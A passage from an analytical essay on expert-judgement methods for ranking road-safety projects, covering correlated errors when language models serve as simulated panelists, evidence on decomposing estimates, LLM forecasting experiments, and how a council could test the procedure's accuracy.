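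*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examines rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A model's error on each question has a random part, which changes every time someone asks, and a fixed part, which doesn't. Averaging many answers from one model removes the random part but leaves the fixed part.

Different models also share much of the fixed error. Its correlation between pairs of models averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures that limit the influence of extreme questions. Averaging 15 models should have reduced the fixed error by a factor of 3.87 if the models had been independent, but in one comparison averaging didn't reduce the error at all.

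A standard formula shows what such correlations mean for a panel. If n experts are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With ρ = 0.65, 15 models are worth about 1.5 independent experts, and adding more can never raise this above 1.54. Human experts share errors too, because they read the same research. If their correlation were 0.3, for example, 15 of them would be worth about 2.9.

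Shared errors also weaken voting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a human expert who can recognise a good answer might gain more from seeing all the models' answers than from seeing only the majority answer.

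Choosing models from different companies may reduce shared errors a little. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer share more errors, although the study of rough estimates found no clear difference between families. The 2025 paper also found that more accurate models share more errors, so better models may not make a simulated panel more diverse. Keeping the models from seeing one another's answers does not solve the problem, since models kept apart in this way still agreed in *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals.

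Averaging several models makes a result more repeatable, but Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues prove that it can't separate two options more clearly than the best single model does. If one model scores a roundabout 0.3 points higher than a camera programme and another scores it 0.1 higher, the average lead is 0.2.

Counting each copy of a model as a separate expert would be particularly damaging in the Kyiv procedure. Suppose four human experts estimate that lower speeds have twice the impact of safer junctions, and five copies of a model estimate four times. The pooled ratio is 2.94 if every copy counts and 2.30 if the model counts once. The agreement index would also rise, because five of the nine experts would be nearly identical, and the software would give the copies' comparisons more weight because they match. The engineer should therefore average all the copies of a model first and give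 the result one vote at most.

### The case for and against replacing the panel

The main argument for replacing human experts with language models is that human panels are slow and expensive. According to Lorenz and Fritz, a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A graph with 31 goals and five sub-goals under each needs 310 pairwise comparisons from every expert. A model can make all of them without fatigue, give a reason for each, and redo them when the evidence changes. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level study, GPT-5.1's central estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Reconvening the original 22 experts to update their estimates would have been much harder.

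Human panels are also an uncertain baseline for judging a model, because groups of human experts disagree with one another, according to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026). The workshop participants still considered human specialists the most valid source, and saw calibrating simulated experts against known outcomes as a key unsolved problem. They recommended using simulated experts only within a structured process such as Delphi.

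The case against replacing human panelists with models is stronger where local or unwritten knowledge matters. For example, a model can't take into account that a third of the night drivers on one road work at the same factory unless somebody supplies that fact. A human panel also has several partly independent chances to notice a mistake, while a panel made of copies of one model has little more than one. Simulated experts have agreed best with human ones on probabilities and near-term questions, and less well on open-ended quantities and the distant future, which strategic planners often need to estimate.

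For most councils, it would make sense to divide the work between human experts and a language model. The experts would settle the list of sub-goals and make the top-level comparisons, where an error affects the most projects. The model would make the lower-level comparisons, and the experts would repeat a random sample of them without seeing the model's answers. If the differences in a branch were large enough to change the ranking of projects, the experts would take over that branch.

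The engineer could also give the language model test questions, as in Cooke's classical model. The language model can answer hundreds, whereas a human expert might manage 20. The answers should date from after the language model's training, because otherwise a good score may only show that it has memorised them. Unpublished crash figures from the council's records would work well.

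## Whether decomposition and group estimates improve accuracy

Splitting a question into parts can improve a guess about a fact without improving a forecast or an estimate of an impact, and most of the evidence concerns guesses about facts. Even if every estimate from the panel is good, the goal graph might still rank the council's projects badly.

### Guessing facts in parts

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, asked 151 students up to five questions with known answers. About half answered directly, and the rest estimated several parts of each problem. For instance, to find how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970, the second group estimated the population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those with a Polaroid, the number of packs per owner and the share of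 the film that was colour.

The table gives median error ratios. An error ratio is the larger of the estimate and the true value, divided by the smaller, so 1 is a perfect answer. In each cell, the first number is for direct answers and the second is for answers worked out in parts.

| Question | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Families in the US | – | 1.3 → 1.3 | 1.4 → 1.2 |
| High-school dropouts | 5.3 → 2.2 | 5.4 → 2.3 | 5.9 → 6.0 |
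| Packs of Polaroid colour film | 21.1 → 2.1 | 10.2 → 7.0 | 5.1 → 2.7 |
| Pounds of tobacco produced | 103.2 → 2.1 | 18.0 → 7.4 | 9.0 → 5.7 |
| Postcards sent to a radio contest | – | 831.3 → 147.8 | 351.0 → 184.7 |

Splitting a question into parts did significantly better than asking it directly in nine of the 13 comparisons and worse in one. It helped most with the questions that students knew least about. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the answers built from parts.

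Two of the researchers and a colleague chose the parts for the students, looking for ones that people would know something about. In a small extra test, 11 students who split two questions on their own did worse on both than 11 who received ready-made parts, although the differences were not significant. A Kyiv panel also has to find its own parts.

In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) found that splitting a problem into parts can also make estimates less accurate. They collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. The table gives average error ratios.

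| Problem | True answer | Direct | In parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushels of wheat, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Car accidents | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
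| Bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Inches around a 50-cent coin | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold improvement for the six large numbers, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other to get this figure. Dividing the ratios gives factors of 0.7, 1.3, 1.7, 6.6, 20 and 50, so the typical improvement was closer to three- or fourfold.

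For the four smaller numbers, splitting the question significantly improved the estimates for the coin and significantly worsened those for Argentine immigrants. The other two changes were not significant, so the evidence that splitting harms accuracy depends heavily on the immigrant question. People disagreed about each part of that question as much as about the total, so splitting it had not made it easier.

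MacGregor and Armstrong also reanalysed two earlier studies, including the one from 1975. Splitting had helped with all nine problems that had large, uncertain answers, but had no overall effect on the other six. They therefore recommend splitting only when the answer is very large and very uncertain, and when people can estimate the parts more easily than the whole.

The experiments give more support to splitting a question such as how many car trips residents make at night than to splitting an estimate of an impact, because an impact coefficient is never larger than 1 and the ratios that experts give rarely exceed 9. Whether a number is large also depends partly on the unit, since a distance has more digits in inches than in miles.

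Splitting a question into parts also made people slightly less overconfident, but no more likely to get close to the truth. People who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, and 11% were. People who answered in parts expected 33% to be that close, and 9% were.

### How errors cancel or multiply

Suppose 100,000 people in the city drive, and each makes an average of two night-time trips a week, for a total of 200,000 trips. An expert who guesses 125,000 drivers and 1.6 trips gets the right total because the errors cancel. If both guesses are 25% too high, the total is 312,500, which is 56% too high.

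Suppose a direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 4, while an expert could instead multiply estimates of three parts, each typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3, so splitting helps a little. If all three errors go in the same direction, the product is wrong by a factor of 8, which is worse than the direct guess. The review chapter *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation* warns that such correlated errors are a particular problem when the parts are multiplied.

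Adding estimates is safer than multiplying them. If four equal parts are each wrong by 20%, their total is typically wrong by 10% if the errors are independent, and by 20% if they all go in the same direction. The percentage error can be much larger when some parts are negative. If a plan prevents ten deaths and causes eight, independent errors of 10% in each figure typically make the net effect of two deaths wrong by about 1.3, which is more than half.

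The goal graph involves both multiplying and adding, and the errors along one path can easily be correlated. For example, an expert with too much faith in speed control may overestimate both how much cameras slow drivers and how much slower driving reduces deaths.

### What averaging guarantees

Averaging several experts' estimates carries less risk than splitting a question. Suppose three experts estimate that a measure will prevent 4, 7 and 13 deaths, and the true number is 9. Their squared errors are 25, 4 and 16, which average 15. The average estimate is 8, which has a squared error of 1. The difference, 14, is the variance of the three estimates.

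This relationship always holds:

squared error of the average = average squared error − variance of the estimates

The panel's average never has a larger squared error than its members have on average, because the variance of their estimates can't be negative. The same is true of geometric means if errors are measured in logarithms. One member can still be more accurate than the panel's average, and averaging helps little when the experts share a mistake. If they had said 5, 6 and 7, the average squared error would have been 9.7 and the squared error of the average would have been 9.

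The guarantee applies only to simple averaging. Results for Delphi and IDEA suggest that feedback and discussion can improve the estimates further, but the evidence is limited.

### Work times and sales

The Kyiv method also needs time estimates. In *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate how long they would need for whole software projects and for each subtask. The students gave ranges as well as single estimates. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of those ranges, compared with the roughly 2% expected if the students had judged their uncertainty correctly.

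Splitting the projects into subtasks did not make the students' ranges more realistic, and neither did training, different wording or a different order of questions. A procedure that encouraged the students to set generous upper and lower limits did help. For delays, the road panel could similarly ask what might make the effect of a roundabout arrive much earlier or later than expected, and only then ask for the range.

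Businesses face a similar choice when they forecast demand. A retailer can forecast a region's sales directly, or forecast each shop's sales and add them up. Kremer, Siemsen and Thomas, in *The Sum and Its Parts*, compared the two approaches and identified two biases in people's judgement that affect which one does better, so adding up the parts is not automatically better.

Splitting may also help when a forecaster has a reason to exaggerate. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* on *The Folly of Forecasting*, a study of a manufacturing company, reports that breaking sales forecasts down by source of demand made them more accurate and less optimistic. This is probably because inflated figures for several named sources are harder to defend than one inflated total. If a road panel includes someone who sells speed cameras, this would be a good reason to split the estimates,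 even if splitting did not reduce honest errors.

### Probabilities of future events

Forecasters often split a question about a future event into steps that all have to happen, then multiply the probabilities. A forum post, *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, examines whether this gives better forecasts than estimating the probability directly. It relies on a 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, who found only a few studies comparing split forecasts with direct ones, some of which favoured splitting. In one, people predicted a series of figures more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. But predicting a series of figures is quite different from multiplying the probabilities of events. Lawrence and colleagues also note that splitting can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole, or if the extra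 questions tire people.

The post also cites several writers who argue that multiplying probabilities reliably makes events look too unlikely. Suppose a camera programme depends on seven things going right, from a council vote to a reliable supplier, and an expert gives each an 80% chance. Multiplying these gives the programme a 21% chance of success. But if the council votes for the programme by a large majority, the later steps probably become more likely. If the vote has an 80% chance of passing and each of the other six steps has a 95% chance once it has passed, the programme's chance of success is 59%.

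In the comments, one reader replied that the evidence against splitting was as weak as the evidence for it. The author changed the title accordingly, but still considered the conceptual arguments decent evidence against multiplying probabilities. Another reader thought the answer must be "it depends", because splitting clearly helps with some questions, such as estimating the mass of the Earth. This reader added that research could at most show which kinds of split are useful. That seems right and fits the experiments on factual questions.

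The post proposes an experiment in which four forecasters would make 70 forecasts in under six hours, some by breaking the question into parts and some directly. This is probably too few forecasts to show which method is more accurate. Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. If scores on single questions vary by about 0.16, as in a recent study of language models, an experiment with 35 forecasts of each kind could reliably detect only differences of about 0.1 or more. The differences in recent tests have been closer to 0.01.

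### Tests with language models

Language models can answer enough questions for researchers to detect small differences in accuracy. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 additions to a basic prompt, using four models and 100 questions. Three of the additions involved decomposition.

| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
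|---|---|
| Split the forecast into key events and combine their probabilities | +0.007 |
| Estimate the main components and combine them | +0.008 |
| Split the forecast into time periods | −0.008 |

None of these changes was statistically significant. The models date from 2024 and got no new information from splitting the question, so the result mainly shows that telling an older model to split a question does little by itself to improve accuracy.

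Splitting a question may be more useful when it leads to new research. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote three to five informative sub-questions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the sub-questions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results in its final forecast. The Brier score improved from 0.141 without splitting to 0.132 with it, and the split version did better in 94.4% of random resamples of the questions. But the split version also used more research, and most of the extra research was two days more recent, so either difference could explain the improvement.

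Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, made a fairer comparison between forecasting related questions and forecasting the same question repeatedly. For each question, they generated several related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. GPT-5.1 forecast them all, and a smaller model trained for the task revised the set of forecasts, using the reasoning behind them. On 1,587 test questions, this improved the Brier score by 9.3%. The researchers then trained another version on ten separate forecasts of the same question instead of related questions. It improved the score by 8.9%, which was not significantly different.

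The gain in accuracy therefore seems to have come from the extra forecasts and reasoning rather than from the relationships between questions. The related questions did make the forecasts more consistent. With them, violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes must add up to 1 fell by 86%, compared with 58% when the model saw only repeated forecasts.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 only to make each set of forecasts consistent, it removed every inconsistency, but the Brier score got 4% worse. The related questions were logical variants of the original, not causes of the event, so the study doesn't directly test the kind of decomposition a goal graph uses.

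Splitting also depends on choosing useful sub-questions. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to predict which sub-questions their own forecasts would disagree on, where a different answer might have changed the conclusion. Across repeated forecasts of 59 basketball games and 15 other events, the predictions matched the actual disagreements less often than a random shuffle of the same items would have. In one game, a model expected free throws to be important, but the forecasts disagreed about how often one team had forced its opponents to lose the ball.

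The factors the models listed may still be important, because a factor can matter even if every forecast agrees on it. Most of the models were also small. For a panel, the result suggests that the knowledge engineer should first collect rough private estimates of each project's effect, then look for the assumptions that explain the differences, rather than ask the experts to predict where they will disagree.

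### Checks on pairwise weights and goal graphs

None of these experiments tested pairwise comparison or a goal graph. Published checks on those methods use several standards, most of which Kadenko and Tsyganok describe in their survey of ways to judge expert methods.

| Standard | Example | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated weights | Correct comparisons with random errors added | Whether real experts make errors like these |
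| Known quantities | Areas of figures, coloured pixels, national incomes | Whether people who judge sizes well also judge causes well |
| The experts' own opinion | Choosing the chart that looks most accurate | Whether the opinion is correct |
| Another method | Two calculations that give the same weights | Whether both are wrong |
| A real decision | The choice of a site for Disneyland in China | Whether it was a good decision |

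The Disneyland case comes from Saaty, who considers a result legitimate if it matches the decision-maker's independent choice. Such a match gives some reassurance that the method reflects what the decision-maker cares about. But if the council rejected every result that differed from its own choice, the method could never improve a decision.

The best evidence of accuracy so far comes from tests on known quantities. In the Kyiv group's test with coloured pixels, groups of three were wrong by about 13% on average. The error in an impact coefficient is probably larger, because participants in that test could see what they were comparing, while a road expert cannot see how many deaths a future speed limit will prevent.

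Kadenko and Tsyganok, who prefer simulation, conclude that the usual concept of accuracy does not apply to methods based on expert judgement, but it clearly applies to a forecast of road deaths.

Among the Kyiv group's own applications, the model of the campaign against the Academy of Sciences came closest to being checked against a real outcome. The academy's funding rose after the year with the highest score. None of these checks compares a goal graph's ranking of projects with what the projects later achieved.

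### Why an impact coefficient is hard to score

A coefficient describes the effect of changing one sub-goal while the others stay the same, but the city can observe only one outcome. If speeds fall, junctions improve and night traffic grows at the same time, the number of deaths after five years won't show how much each change contributed.

Rescaling makes this harder. In the earlier example, lower speeds would prevent 12 deaths, safer junctions would prevent 6, and night traffic would cause 3. An expert who said 4, 2 and 1 would get the same coefficients but expect a net reduction of 5 deaths rather than 15. Scoring the coefficients could not show which estimate was right, so the engineer needs to record the original figures in deaths.

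The correct coefficients also change whenever the panel adds or removes a sub-goal. A goal such as state security may have no agreed measure of success to check the coefficients against.

The council can still measure some individual effects. Suppose 24 dangerous junctions have 60 serious casualties a year between them, and the council draws lots to decide which 12 to rebuild first. If rebuilding reduces casualties by 40%, the rebuilt half would have about 18 a year and the other half 30, a difference of 12. This difference would typically vary by about 7 due to chance. After two years, the expected difference would be 24, and it would typically vary by only about 10. The council could then compare the measured effect with the panel's prediction.

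### What a fair test would compare

A test of the whole procedure needs projects whose effects somebody will measure but the experts don't yet know, such as road schemes in other cities whose results are still unpublished. The organiser would assign similar experts at random to one of four conditions:

- one expert estimates each project's effect directly
- one expert builds a goal graph and estimates its coefficients
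- several experts estimate each effect directly and the organiser averages their answers
- several experts go through the full Kyiv procedure

A study could measure the effects of splitting the goal and of adding people by comparing direct estimates with goal graphs, and single experts with groups. Each condition should have the same information and total working time. Otherwise, a goal graph might be more accurate only because the experts spent longer on the problem. The organiser could also recalculate each graph with equal coefficients, to see whether the experts' comparisons of sub-goals improve accuracy beyond what the list of sub-goals achieves alone.

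The simplest score would be how often experts in each condition correctly pick the more effective of two projects. For experts who also estimate effects in deaths or injuries, the organiser could score the size of their errors and how often the true value falls within their ranges. The organiser should keep all answers sealed until the projects' results are in, so that nobody can adjust a graph to fit those results.

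Such a test would have to be large. If the full procedure picked the better project 65% of the time and direct group estimates did so 55% of the time, the organiser would need about 370 independent pairs of projects per condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Fewer would be enough if every condition judged the same pairs. A dozen projects in one city make 66 pairs, but these don't count as 66 independent tests because many of them share a project. The test would therefore need many cities.

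A single council can help test whether decomposition improves accuracy with little extra work. Before the panel sees any calculated ratings, each expert can write down a direct estimate of how many deaths or serious injuries each project will prevent. The council can store these estimates with the goal graph, then compare the direct estimates and the calculated ratings with the measured effects once the projects are complete.
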